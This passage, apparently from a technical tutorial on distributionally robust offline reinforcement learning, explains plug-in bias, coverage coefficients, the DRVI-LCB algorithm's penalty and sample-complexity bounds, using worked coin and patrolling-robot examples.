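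Some other sets have an even simpler form. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the opponent multiply each nominal probability by any factor between 1/Λ and Λ, as long as the total stays at 1. The worst case is then a weighted average of two quantities under q:

(1/Λ) × (mean value) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean of the worst 1/(Λ+1) of outcomes)

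In the example with values 0, 5 and 10, let Λ be 2. The worst third of outcomes consists of the 10% with value 0 and 23.3% with value 5, so its mean is 3.5. The worst case is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 5.5. This happens to equal the earlier total variation answer, but here the opponent raises the probability of the lowest value only from 0.1 to 0.2.

### What happens when the log's frequencies replace the true ones

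The dual forms require expectations under q, but the learner has only q̂, the recorded frequencies of the next states. Replacing q with q̂ gives the plug-in estimate. Shi and Chi point out that the robust value is highly nonlinear in the nominal model, unlike the ordinary expected value of the next state, which is linear in q. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, note that this nonlinearity generally makes the plug-in estimate biased.

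The plug-in estimate is biased upwards because the worst-case value is a convex function of q. For a fixed η, the total variation objective is linear in q. For a fixed λ, the KL objective is minus a logarithm of something linear in q, which makes it convex. Maximising over η or λ preserves convexity. The frequencies q̂ are correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality, for a fixed V, the plug-in estimate is on average at least as high as the true worst case. The learner chooses η or λ to maximise a noisy objective, so it tends to choose values at which noise raises the objective.

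The coin shows this most clearly with a single record. If the record is heads, q̂ gives heads a probability of 1, and a KL set around that distribution contains nothing else. The estimate is 10. If the record is tails, the estimate is 0. The average is 6, the ordinary mean with no robustness at all. More records reduce the bias:

| Records at the pair | Average plug-in estimate (true worst case 3.78) |
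|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 3.79 |

With 10 records, the bias is only 0.13, far smaller than the estimate's standard deviation of about 1.6. But the bias has the same sign at every pair, while random errors at different pairs partly cancel. Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds another upward error, because that action is often the one whose records are most favorable by chance. Pessimistic penalties guard against both upward errors.

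The R-contamination set does not have this problem. Its worst case, (1 − R) × E_q[V] + R × V_min, is linear in q, so Wang and Zou can update from a single next state without bias. For the values 0, 5 and 10 with R = 0.2, the worst case is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. The estimate from a single record is 0, 4 or 8, which averages 6 under q. A total variation set of radius 0.2 gives the same single-record estimates, but its true worst case is 5.5, so their average is too high.

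With total variation, splitting the records reverses the direction of the bias. The learner can choose η from one half and compute the expectation from the other. Any η gives a number no higher than the true worst case, and the second half estimates that number without bias. With two records from the example, using both records for both steps gives an average estimate of 5.67, while using one to choose η and the other to evaluate it gives an average of 4.35. The split estimate errs on the safe side, but with so few records its error is much larger than that of the unsplit estimate.

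Wang, Si and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. For each update, they draw a random whole number N ≥ 0, whose probabilities fall geometrically, and then sample 2^(N+1) next states. They compute the plug-in estimate from the full batch and subtract the average of the estimates from its two halves. This difference measures how much the estimate changes when the sample doubles. They divide the difference by the probability of the N they drew and add the result to the value of one sampled next state. Averaged over N, these corrections equal the total change in the estimate from one sampled next state to infinitely many. For the coin, the first correction averages 4.9 − 6.0, or about −1.1, and later ones lower the estimate to 3.78.

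This method assumes the learner can query a simulator. If the probability that N = 0 is 0.6, an update uses six next states on average, so a pair's 100 records would run out after about 17 updates. Sometimes a single update needs more than 100. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025), which concerns long-run reward per step, limits the number of doublings according to the desired accuracy. With such a limit, the result still has the bias that a plug-in estimate has at the largest sample size allowed.

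### Bad outcomes missing from the log

Rare outcomes cause a more serious error. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.01. A log with 100 records of this action has a 37% chance of containing no bad outcome. The log needs 299 records to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

With a KL radius of 0.1, the opponent can raise the bad outcome's probability from 1% to about 8%, so the true worst-case value is 9.2. The table below shows how the estimate depends on the number of bad outcomes among the 100 records, and includes a total variation radius of 0.1 for comparison.

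| Bad outcomes in 100 records | KL estimate | Total variation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

If the log has no bad outcome, the KL estimate does not account for one, whatever the radius. A single record changes the KL estimate by 0.8, eight times as much as it changes the total variation estimate. The total variation estimate is less sensitive because its set also allows next states that are not in the log. But if a programmer takes V_min only from the next states recorded at this pair, the total variation estimate also rises to 10.

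The KL error grows with the radius. Once σ reaches log(100), or about 4.6, the opponent can make the bad outcome certain, so the true worst case is 0, but the estimate from a log without that outcome is still 10. In the worst-path regime, Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed from a simulator that can be queried is proportional to the number of state-action pairs divided by p_min, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly enough to see every possible next state at least once. When σ is below both p_min and (1 − γ)², their upper bound is of the same order as for ordinary reinforcement learning.

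Choosing a larger radius to be cautious can therefore make a KL estimate depend more on events that the log may not contain. The engineers cannot determine from the log alone whether a missing outcome is impossible or just happened not to occur. If they know that the simulator can produce a fall, they can check whether the log has any falls at the relevant pairs.

### Evaluating one policy

The same update can evaluate a policy that someone has already chosen. Shi and Chi give the equation that its robust Q function satisfies:

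Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of E_p[V],  where V(s′) = Σ π(b | s′) Q(s′,b)

The sum runs over actions b. This update differs from the robust Bellman operator only in that V averages over the policy's actions instead of taking the best one. The learner counts the next states at each state-action pair, starts with Q = 0, and repeats the update with the dual form in place of the minimum. This update is also a contraction, so the estimates converge to a single answer.

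Suppose the log for the toy robot contains 100 fast steps, 5 of which end in a fall. The policy is always to move fast, and the total variation radius is 0.10. A fallen robot has value 0, and v is the current estimate for an upright one. The dual form is largest at η = v, where it equals v − 0.05v − 0.10v = 0.85v. Each round replaces v with 1 + 0.9 × 0.85v, and the estimates approach 4.26, the worst-case value found earlier.

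If the log contained 3 falls, the estimate would be 4.61, and with 7 falls it would be 3.95. Their average is 4.28, slightly above 4.26. With only two outcomes, each update is linear in the fall rate, so the excess comes from using the same count in every round. Ordinary policy evaluation has this bias too.

Errors add up over the rounds, but their total is bounded. If every estimated worst-case expectation is within c of the correct one when V equals the policy's true robust values, then the final Q values are within γc/(1 − γ) of the true ones, or 9c when γ = 0.9.

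When there are too many states for a table, Bennett and colleagues estimate the robust Q function by repeated regression. In each round, they estimate the threshold below which the worst 1/(Λ+1) of next-state values fall, given the state and action. They then fit the new Q function to the reward plus the discounted worst-case value from their formula.

An estimated worst-case value can be too high, and then it is not a lower bound. Bennett and colleagues therefore also work out how precise their estimate is. They combine the robust Q function and the threshold with an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst-case model, relative to the log. Small errors in these three estimates largely cancel in the final value. With enough data, the final value's error is approximately normal, so an analyst can compute a confidence interval and use its lower end. They also prove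 that if certain estimates are wrong, the bounds remain valid but may be wider than necessary. These results hold for large samples, and the analyst still has to choose Λ.

Bennett and colleagues also point out that robust evaluation can be hard even if the policy being evaluated produced the log. This is the easy case in ordinary evaluation, because the log contains each state about as often as the policy visits it, but in the worst-case model the same policy may spend its time in other states. Suppose the robot slides into a certain corner on one step in 10,000 in the simulator but on one in ten in the worst-case model. The policy's robust value then depends heavily on what happens in that corner, and a log of 10,000 steps would contain about one visit.

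## Checking what the logged data cover

The difficulty that Bennett and colleagues describe for evaluation affects learning too, because the log must also cover the state-action pairs that a good policy would visit under the other models in U. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the mismatch between log and target to both the behaviour policy and the change of model, whereas in ordinary offline learning only the behaviour policy causes it.

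### A corner that the simulator rarely visits

Suppose a robot patrols 10 positions, one of which is a corner. In the simulator it slides into the corner on one step in 2,000, and once there it gets out on half of its steps. If x is the chance of sliding in and y the chance of getting out, a robot that starts elsewhere has an occupancy of the corner, as a share of its total discounted time, of

γx / (1 − γ(1 − x − y))

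which is about 0.001 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that the behaviour policy happens to be the best robust policy, and that the log contains each pair as often as that policy visits it.

A KL set lets the opponent raise x and lower y:

| KL radius | Chance of sliding in | Chance of getting out | Highest occupancy of the corner | Ratio to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 50% | 0.001 | 1 |
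| 0.01 | 0.6% | 43% | 0.014 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 3.2% | 28% | 0.098 | 100 |
| 0.19 | 5.2% | 20% | 0.20 | 200 |

A total variation radius of 0.10 also raises the occupancy to about 0.20. A log of 100,000 records contains about 100 from the corner regardless of the radius, so widening the uncertainty set makes the same log less adequate.

### Four coverage conditions

Here, d_log(s,a) is the probability that a logged record comes from the state-action pair (s,a), d(s,a; π, P) is the occupancy of policy π under model P, and π* is the best robust policy. There are S states and A actions.

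The simplest condition sets a minimum frequency for every pair:

d_log(s,a) ≥ d_min > 0

Shi and Chi attribute it to Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. Since the frequencies add up to 1, d_min can be at most 1/(SA).

Panaganti and colleagues instead compare the log with what policies do in the simulator. They assume that for some finite C,

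d(s,a; π, P°) / d_log(s,a) ≤ √C

for every pair and every policy π. The log may omit pairs that no policy can reach in the simulator, but it must contain all the others, including those that only bad policies visit.

Shi and Chi consider a single policy, π*, but under every model in U. Their robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient is

C*_rob = max over P in U and all (s,a) of  min{ d(s,a; π*, P), 1/S } / d_log(s,a)

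where 0/0 counts as 0. The coefficient of Blanchet and colleagues also concerns π* under every model in U, but it averages over pairs instead of taking the largest ratio. They define it step by step for a finite horizon. In discounted form it is

C_sq = max over P in U of  E[ ( d(s,a; π*, P) / d_log(s,a) )² ]

with (s,a) drawn from the log. Writing out the expectation gives Σ d²/d_log, which is the average ratio over the pairs that π* itself visits. It equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence of the policy's occupancy from the log.

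Averaging makes C_sq less sensitive to pairs that π* rarely visits. If π* visits a pair on 0.1% of steps under a perturbed model and the pair appears in 0.001% of the logged records, the ratio of 100 makes C*_rob at least 100 but adds only 0.1 to C_sq.

The next table shows all four conditions applied to the patrolling robot, with four actions at each position and a KL radius of 0.19. One log comes from π*, which always takes the same action at a given position. The other has equal numbers of records for all 40 position-action pairs.

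| Condition | Policies considered | Models considered | Log made by π* | Uniform log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency d_min | none in particular | none in particular | 0, so it fails | 0.025 |
| Panaganti and colleagues, largest ratio | all | P° only | infinite | at most 40 |
| Shi and Chi, C*_rob | π* | all in U | 100 | at most 4 |
| Blanchet and colleagues, C_sq | π* | all in U | at least 40 | at most 40 |

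A positive minimum frequency implies the other three conditions, with both the largest ratio and C_sq at most 1/d_min.

### What clipping at 1/S does

In the corner example, the unclipped ratio is 0.2/0.001 = 200. Shi and Chi cap occupancy at 1/S, the average across states, which is 0.1 here, so the clipped ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100. If the other nine positions share the rest of the log equally, their clipped ratios are at most about 0.9, so the corner alone determines C*_rob.

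Shi and Chi's sufficient sample size is proportional to S × C*_rob, so other things being equal this log must be 100 times as large as one with a coefficient of 1. They also prove that no method can avoid this dependence for some ranges of the radius. To have 100 records of the right action in the corner, the log made by π* needs 100,000 records and the uniform log needs 4,000, which is the same ratio as between coefficients of 100 and 4.

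Clipping might seem to hide a shortage of data at the most important states, but the loss is small. The estimation error at a pair shrinks like 1/√(N d_log), and it matters in proportion to the policy's occupancy d. The total error is then of the order of

Σ d / √(N d_log)

with one term per state, because π* takes one action in each. If no unclipped ratio exceeds C, each term is at most √(Cd/N). The sum of √d over S states is at most √S, so the total is at most √(SC/N). Now suppose that C bounds only the clipped ratio. States with occupancy below 1/S still contribute at most √(SC/N) together. Each state above 1/S contributes at most d√(SC/N), and since the occupancies add up to at most 1, these states too contribute at most √(SC/N). Clipping therefore at most doubles the bound for a given C, while C itself can be up to S times smaller.

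Clipping also explains the entry of 4 in the table. In a uniform log, d_log is 1/(SA) at every state-action pair. Clipping limits the numerator to 1/S, so the ratio is at most A, or 4, regardless of the radius or the opponent's actions. Without clipping, a policy that spent all its time at one pair would have a ratio of SA, or 40.

### Pairs that the log never contains

If a different behaviour policy kept the robot out of the corner, d_log would be 0 there, while π* would still visit it under some models. C*_rob would then be infinite however much data that policy logged, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

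The missing records affect the robust value far more than the ordinary one. Suppose each step earns 1 at the other nine positions and an unknown reward, either 1 or 0, in the corner. The value of π* in the simulator is then either 100 or 99.9, but its robust value over the KL set of radius 0.19 is either 100 or about 80, and the log contains no evidence for one over the other. Shi and Chi's algorithm handles this by giving any unlogged pair a value of zero, so the learned policy may take long detours to avoid the corner even if it is harmless.

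A pair can be missing harmlessly if no model in U takes π* there, because 0/0 counts as 0. In a KL set this covers every state that π* cannot reach in the simulator. (Blanchet and colleagues' average gives unlogged pairs no weight at all if one reads it literally. The condition makes sense only if the ratio counts as infinite at an unlogged pair that π* can reach.)

Total variation sets require much more coverage. With a radius of ρ at every pair, for any given state, some model in U sends the robot there with probability at least ρ on every step, so that state has an occupancy of at least γρ. The coefficient is therefore finite only if the log contains every state, together with the action that π* takes there. "Partial coverage" then means only that the log can omit the other actions.

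The pair for at least one of the S states appears in at most 1/S of the records, so C_sq is at least (γρ)²S for any log. With ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and a million states, this lower bound is about 9,800. With infinitely many states, C_sq is infinite. Blanchet and colleagues state a total variation guarantee that extends to infinite state spaces, but its coverage assumption cannot hold if the opponent may move probability to any state. The engineers would have to restrict which states the opponent can move probability to.

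### Whether coverage in the simulator can be enough

Panaganti and colleagues assume bounded ratios only under P°, even though their uncertainty set also contains models under which a policy visits other states more often. This assumption suffices in their setting because they also assume a fail-state. The corner example suggests that it would be too weak without one.

Their proof tracks how an error in the value function spreads from one step to the previous one. Let V be the true robust value function and V′ an estimate, and let q be the nominal next-state distribution. With a fail-state, the lowest value is 0 in both, and the dual form of the worst case becomes

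max over η of { E_q[min(V, η)] − ρη }

For any η, capping V and V′ at η cannot widen the gap between them, and the term ρη is the same for both. It follows that

| worst case of V − worst case of V′ | ≤ E_q |V − V′|

An error at any next state is therefore weighted by at most the simulator's probability of reaching that state. Applying the inequality at every step produces only distributions under P°, so the proof doesn't require the data to cover distributions under a perturbed model.

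This is because the opponent always moves probability to the fail-state. No other next state becomes more likely, and the fail-state's value is already known. For example, at γ = 0.9, the toy robot that always moves fast has an upright-state occupancy of 0.69 in the simulator, where it falls on 5% of steps, and 0.43 when it falls on 15%.

Without a fail-state, the inequality gains a term equal to ρ times the error in the lowest state value, and the log may contain little data on the state with that value. With a KL set, the opponent raises the probability of low-valued states that the learner still has to learn about, as in the corner. Both cases need some assumption about coverage beyond P°.

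The proof does have a smaller gap, because it applies an assumption about discounted occupancies to the distribution of states at each separate step. Panaganti and colleagues note that these differ. Step h has a weight of (1 − γ)γʰ in the occupancy, so bounding the occupancy ratio by √C bounds the ratio at step h only by √C/((1 − γ)γʰ), which is 29 times as large for γ = 0.9 and h = 10. Assuming the √C bound at every step, including for policies that change from step to step, would close the gap. This assumption is stronger, but it still concerns only P°.

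Blanchet and colleagues, writing a year later, class Panaganti and colleagues' assumption with full-coverage conditions because it concerns every policy, and call their own condition much weaker. Theirs is much weaker for the log made by π* in the table above, but neither condition implies the other. If no policy can reach some state in the simulator, Panaganti and colleagues' condition does not require the log to include it, whereas C_sq over a total variation set is infinite if the log lacks that state.

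### What engineers can check

Nobody can compute these coefficients exactly from a log, because π* and P° are unknown and U depends on P°, but three partial checks are possible.

Visit counts are the easiest. The numerator of C*_rob is at most 1/S, so

C*_rob ≤ 1 / (S × the smallest d_log(s,a))

If the rarest of the patrolling robot's 40 pairs has 100 records out of 100,000, the estimated bound is 100, and calculating it requires no knowledge of π* or the radius. If a pair has no records, the engineers need some other reason to believe that π* would never use it. When a pair is absent from N independent records, its frequency is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Shi and Chi point out that records from the same episode are not independent, so the number of separate episodes that reach a pair matters too. For example, a hundred corner records from one episode in which the robot got stuck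 help the engineers estimate how it gets out, but hardly help them estimate how often it slides in.

The next check is the smallest positive next-state frequency at each pair, which Shi and Chi use to set their pessimistic penalty. Multiplying it by the pair's visit count gives the number of records of the rarest next state seen there. If that number is 1 or 2, the log may well have missed other next states. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next record will show a new next state is the number of next states seen exactly once divided by the number of records at that pair. With 200 records and four such states, it is 2%.

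This check can mislead when the log looks cleanest. A hundred fast steps with one fall have a smallest frequency of 0.01. With no fall at all the smallest frequency is 1, and the pair looks better covered, although the learner now knows nothing about falling. Shi and Chi's theorem guards against such cases with a minimum log size of the order of

1 / (d_min × P_min)

up to a logarithmic factor, where d_min is now the frequency of the rarest pair that the behaviour policy ever visits and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability at any such pair. For the log made by π*, this is 1/(0.001 × 0.0005), or two million records. The formula has an odd side effect. An action that the behaviour policy takes once in a million steps raises the minimum, even if π* never takes it, while an action that it never takes does not.

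Rollouts in a fitted model come closest to estimating C*_rob itself. The engineers estimate transition probabilities from the log, learn a candidate policy, and compute how often it could visit each state-action pair under any model in the set around the estimate. To find a pair's highest occupancy, they can set the reward to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, let the opponent maximise the return instead of minimising it, and multiply the result by 1 − γ. This is an ordinary robust evaluation with the signs reversed, so the dual forms still apply. For the patrolling robot, it would give the corner an occupancy of 0.20, compared with 0.001 in the log.

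A good result from these rollouts has two limits:

- With a KL set, if the robot never slid into the corner on record, the rollouts never go there either, and the check passes just when coverage is worst. Repeating it with a small total variation radius, and a list of the states that the engineers know to exist, exposes the omission.
- The candidate policy is not π*. A pessimistic learner avoids pairs with few records, so its policy tends to look well covered. That supports the estimate of the policy's own robust value, but not the claim that no other policy is much better. Learning a second policy without the pessimistic penalty shows whether robust planning would favour pairs that the log barely contains.

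With continuous states, almost every state in the log appears only once, so the engineers have to count visits to ranges of values, such as speed and tilt. The measured coverage then depends on how wide those ranges are. Panaganti and colleagues tried to ensure coverage when they made their logs. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, they recorded 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that took a random action 30% of the time. For two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops, they recorded a million transitions from a policy trained with a restricted actuator range to add variety.

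## Learning a policy in a small, countable problem

If the engineers can list all the states and actions, the learner can keep a table with one entry per state-action pair and estimate P° by counting. Shi and Chi (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) give an algorithm for this case with KL sets, called distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds (DRVI-LCB). It runs robust value iteration in dual form on the logged frequencies and subtracts a penalty from every estimate.

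### Turning episodes into independent records

The finite-horizon version starts from K recorded episodes of H steps each. Records from the same episode depend on one another, because the next state at one step is the state recorded at the following step. The number of records for each state at step 5 therefore depends on the transitions at step 4, but the usual error bounds treat these counts as fixed in advance.

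Shi and Chi remove this dependence with a subsampling procedure from Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Split the episodes into two halves, a main one and an auxiliary one.
2. For each state and step, count the visits n in the auxiliary half and compute n − 10√(n log(HS/δ)), or zero if this is negative.
3. Draw that many records of the same state and step at random from the main half, or take all of them if there are fewer.

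The counts now come from one half and the transitions from the other. The subtraction in the second step makes it very likely that the main half has enough records.

This discards a lot of data. If the logarithm is 10, a state with 1,000 visits in the auxiliary half keeps no records. With 4,000 visits it keeps 2,000, and with 10,000 it keeps about 6,800 of its roughly 20,000 records in the whole log. The procedure is there to make the proof work, and an engineer with a short log would probably do better to count every record and accept that the theorem no longer strictly applies.

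For discounted problems, Shi and Chi assume that the log consists of N independent transitions. They expect the subsampling to work for a single long recording too, which is the form a robot's log often takes, but they leave that extension to others.

### The backward pass

Starting from the recorded next-state frequencies q̂, the learner sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards from h = H to h = 1:

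Q̂_h(s,a) = max{ 0, r_h(s,a) + max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ log E_q̂[exp(−V̂_{h+1}/λ)] − λσ ] − b_h(s,a) }

Here b_h(s,a) is the penalty, and V̂_h(s) is the largest Q̂_h(s,a) over the actions. The learned policy π̂ takes the action with that largest value. A state-action pair with no records gets a penalty of H, so its estimate is zero.

In the discounted version, the learner starts from Q = 0 and repeats the update, multiplying the worst-case term by γ each time. (Shi and Chi's printed dual update omits the γ, although their definition of the operator includes it.) The penalised update is still a contraction. The estimates approach their limit from below, so stopping early makes them too low.

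### The penalty, factor by factor

For the finite-horizon version, Shi and Chi set

b_h(s,a) = min{ c · (H/σ) · √( log(KHS/δ) / (P̂_min · n) ), H }

where n is the number of records at the pair and step, P̂_min is the smallest positive next-state frequency among them, and c is a constant. The discounted penalty has the same structure, with 1/(1−γ) in place of H, a slightly different logarithm and some small extra terms.

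The formula follows from the dual form. For a fixed λ, replacing q with q̂ changes the worst-case value by λ times the logarithm of Ẑ/Z, where Z is E_q[exp(−V/λ)] and Ẑ is its estimate. This ratio is a weighted average of q̂(s′)/q(s′) over the next states, so its relative error is at most the largest relative error among the next-state frequencies. A next state with probability q(s′) has a relative error of about 1/√(n q(s′)), which is largest for the rarest next state. This is why the formula contains P̂_min and n. The best λ is at most H/σ, which gives the factor in front. The logarithm in the formula makes the bound hold at all pairs and steps at once, except with a probability of order δ.

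The coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Heads leads to a state worth 1 and tails to a state worth 0, so with σ = 0.1 the true worst-case value is 0.378. The example also uses H = 2, P̂_min = 0.4, c = 1 and a logarithmic term equal to 10.

| Records at the pair | Formula before the cap | Penalty | Coin's estimate after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
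| 70,000 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With 1,000 records, the formula gives a value above 2, which is the most any policy could earn in two steps. The coin's estimate rises above zero only after about 70,000 records.

With 10,000 records, the worst-case estimate has a standard error of about 0.005, so the penalty of 1.0 is about 200 times the standard error. Most of the excess comes from the factor H/σ, which allows for a λ of up to 20, while the best λ for this coin is about 1.1.

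### Setting the constant

Shi and Chi's theorems require c to be "sufficiently large" but don't give a number. In the coin example, even c = 1 removes all the information in 10,000 records. If the penalty pushes every action's estimate to zero, the actions tie, and the learned policy depends on how the program breaks ties. Engineers should therefore check how many of the table's entries are zero before they trust the policy.

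A constant of 0.02 would make the coin's penalty about four standard errors at both 1,000 and 10,000 records. Suppose the learner must choose between this coin and a safe action that always leads to a state worth 0.5. The log has five records of the coin, all heads, and 1,000 records of the safe action. Without a penalty, the coin's estimate is 1.0, so the learner picks the coin. With c = 0.02, the penalties are 0.57 for the coin and 0.04 for the safe action, which reduces their estimates to 0.43 and 0.46. The learner then picks the safe action, which is correct because the coin's true worst case is 0.378.

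If one of the five records had been tails, P̂_min would have been 0.2 and the penalty 1.26. So the penalty is smallest when all the records agree, a weakness it shares with the coverage check that uses P̂_min.

The right value of c also depends on the radius σ. At σ = 0.001, c = 0.02 gives a penalty of 2 at 10,000 records, although the standard error is still about 0.005. If c stays fixed in a sweep over radii, the estimates will collapse to zero at small radii for reasons unrelated to robustness. Scaling c roughly in proportion to σ avoids this.

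Unlike the radius, c concerns only the sampling gap, so the log contains evidence about it. The engineers can treat the fitted model as the simulator and generate many artificial logs from it. They can then run the algorithm on each log with several values of c and compare the robust values of the resulting policies, which they can compute exactly in the fitted model. Like the rollouts used to check coverage, this test cannot account for next states that the real log missed.

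### Why the penalty gives a guarantee

If the penalty at every state-action pair is at least as large as the estimation error there, then V̂ never exceeds the true robust value of the learned policy. This holds trivially after the last step, and each backward update preserves it because the penalty cancels any upward error.

Let V* be the robust value of the best robust policy π*, and let P̃ be the model in U that is worst for the estimates V̂. The estimates then fall short by at most

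V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s, π*(s)) + E_P̃[ V*(s′) − V̂(s′) ]

One b is the penalty, and the other covers a downward estimation error. Applying the inequality at every step shows that π̂ loses at most the sum of 2b over the pairs that π* visits under P̃. Penalties at other pairs do not enter the bound, so the log need not contain bad actions. Because P̃ may be any model in U, the coverage coefficient C*_rob has to be taken over all of them.

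The rest is arithmetic. Each step contributes a penalty of order H/σ, divided by the square root of P*_min times the number of records. P*_min is the smallest positive probability of any next state under π*'s actions in the simulator. Averaging over the states that π* visits brings in √(S C*_rob / K), by the clipping argument given earlier, and there are H steps. The total loss is therefore, up to logarithms, of the order of

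(H²/σ) · √( S C*_rob / (P*_min K) )

Setting this equal to ε and multiplying K by H, since each episode has H transitions, gives the sufficient number of transitions in the finite-horizon case:

S C*_rob H⁵ / (P*_min σ² ε²)

For discounted problems, Shi and Chi prove that this many suffice:

S C*_rob / (P*_min (1−γ)⁴ σ² ε²)

Both bounds also require the minimum log size described in the discussion of coverage, which does not depend on ε.

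### What no algorithm can beat

A lower bound is an amount of data that every algorithm needs on at least some problems. In Shi and Chi's version, if the log is smaller than the bound, for any algorithm there is a problem on which its policy is worse than the best by more than ε with probability at least 1/8. They prove one bound for very small radii and another for a narrow range of large ones. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, C stands for C*_rob and P for P*_min.

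| Setting | Radius | Sufficient for DRVI-LCB | Necessary for any algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | at most (1−γ)/20 | SC / (P(1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) | SC / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1/(P(1−γ)σ²) |
| Discounted | log(1/P) − 6 to log(1/P) − 5 | SC / (P(1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) | SC / (P(1−γ)²σ²ε²) | 1/(1−γ)² |
| Finite horizon | at most 1/(20H) | SCH⁵ / (Pσ²ε²) | SCH⁴ / ε² | H/(Pσ²) |
| Finite horizon | log(1/P) − 6 to log(1/P) − 5 | SCH⁵ / (Pσ²ε²) | SCH³ / (Pσ²ε²) | H² |

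The claim of near-optimality in the paper's title depends on the large radii, where the two bounds differ only by the square of the horizon. At these radii, no algorithm can avoid the dependence on S, C*_rob, P*_min and ε. The dependence on σ is less clear because σ stays within 6 of log(1/P*_min) in this range, which ties the factor σ² to P*_min. The result therefore cannot show that data requirements fall like 1/σ² at other radii.

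Both lower bounds also assume a horizon, or effective horizon, of at least 2e⁸, or about 5,960 steps. For discounted problems, they also assume that P*_min is at most 1−γ. Under these conditions, the small-radius bound applies only to radii up to about 0.000008, and the large-radius bound only to radii of at least about 2.7. The coin's radius of 0.1 lies in between, where Shi and Chi prove no lower bound.

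Wang and colleagues cover much of this interval. They prove that when the data contain equally many records of every pair, the total must be at least of the order of

S A σ e^σ / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

for radii from 1−γ up to log(1/p_min). They state this for a simulator that the learner can query, but a log with equal counts is one possible fixed log, so an algorithm that handles all fixed logs cannot do better on it. Just below log(1/p_min), e^σ is close to 1/p_min, and the bound agrees with DRVI-LCB's rate for such a log up to logarithms, including the fourth power of the effective horizon. This suggests that the missing horizon factors at large radii were a weakness of Shi and Chi's lower bound and not of their algorithm.

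At intermediate radii, the sample size sufficient for DRVI-LCB exceeds this lower bound. For σ = 0.1 and P*_min = 0.4, it is about 2,300 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

### Radii close to zero

As σ shrinks, DRVI-LCB's bound grows without limit, even though the problem approaches ordinary offline learning, for which a finite log is enough. The algorithm has the same defect, because its penalty contains 1/σ and so reaches its cap everywhere when σ is small enough.

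The cause is the step that bounds the error by λ times a relative error. When λ is very large, exp(−V/λ) is nearly the same for every next state, so errors in the frequencies almost cancel. The dual objective then behaves like an ordinary average, whose error does not grow with λ, but the penalty is derived without accounting for this cancellation.

For tiny radii there is a simple way round the problem. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL radius of σ allows a total variation distance of at most √(σ/2), so a policy's robust value is lower than its value in the simulator by at most

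γ √(σ/2) / (1−γ)²

For γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.000002, the formula gives 0.09, while the highest possible value is 10. The engineers can therefore run an ordinary offline algorithm and lose at most 0.09 in robust value on top of its usual error. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives about 20, which is useless as a bound because it exceeds the highest possible value.

Wang and colleagues' upper bound stays finite as σ shrinks, but it requires data at every pair. If the data omit some pairs, the method would need a penalty that stays bounded as σ goes to zero.

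### Earlier results with every pair in the log

Before DRVI-LCB, the sample-size results for tabular KL problems needed data on every state-action pair. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2021) worked with a fixed log in which each pair has a minimum frequency. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Toward Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assumed a simulator that the learner can query. Shi and Chi compare the rates for the discounted case, again without constants and logarithms:

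| Result | Sufficient number of transitions |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | S²A exp(O(1/(1−γ))) / ((1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S²A exp(O(1/(1−γ))) / ((1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) |
| Yang and colleagues | S²A / (P_min² (1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) |
| Shi and Chi, with equal frequencies | SA / (P*_min (1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) |

The last row replaces C*_rob with A, the largest value C*_rob can take when all pairs are equally frequent. P_min is the smallest positive transition probability at any pair, so it can be much smaller than P*_min, which covers only π*'s actions. For example, a dangerous action with a one-in-a-million outcome lowers P_min even if no sensible policy takes that action.

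The exponential factor is large even for moderate horizons. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 3 × 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Such a factor arises when a proof divides by Z and uses only the lower bound Z ≥ exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))). Working with relative errors, as in the derivation of the penalty, replaces it with 1/P*_min.

The improvement over Yang and colleagues is at least a factor of S/P*_min, which is 100 for 10 states and a smallest probability of 0.1. A proof that bounds the error for all possible value functions at once introduces an extra factor of S. Bounding the error for the value functions that the algorithm computes is enough, but in a discounted problem these functions depend on the same records in every round. Shi and Chi handle this dependence with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the algorithm's estimates with those from auxiliary problems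 built to break it. The finite-horizon version avoids the difficulty because the estimates for later steps use only records from later steps.

### The gambler's problem

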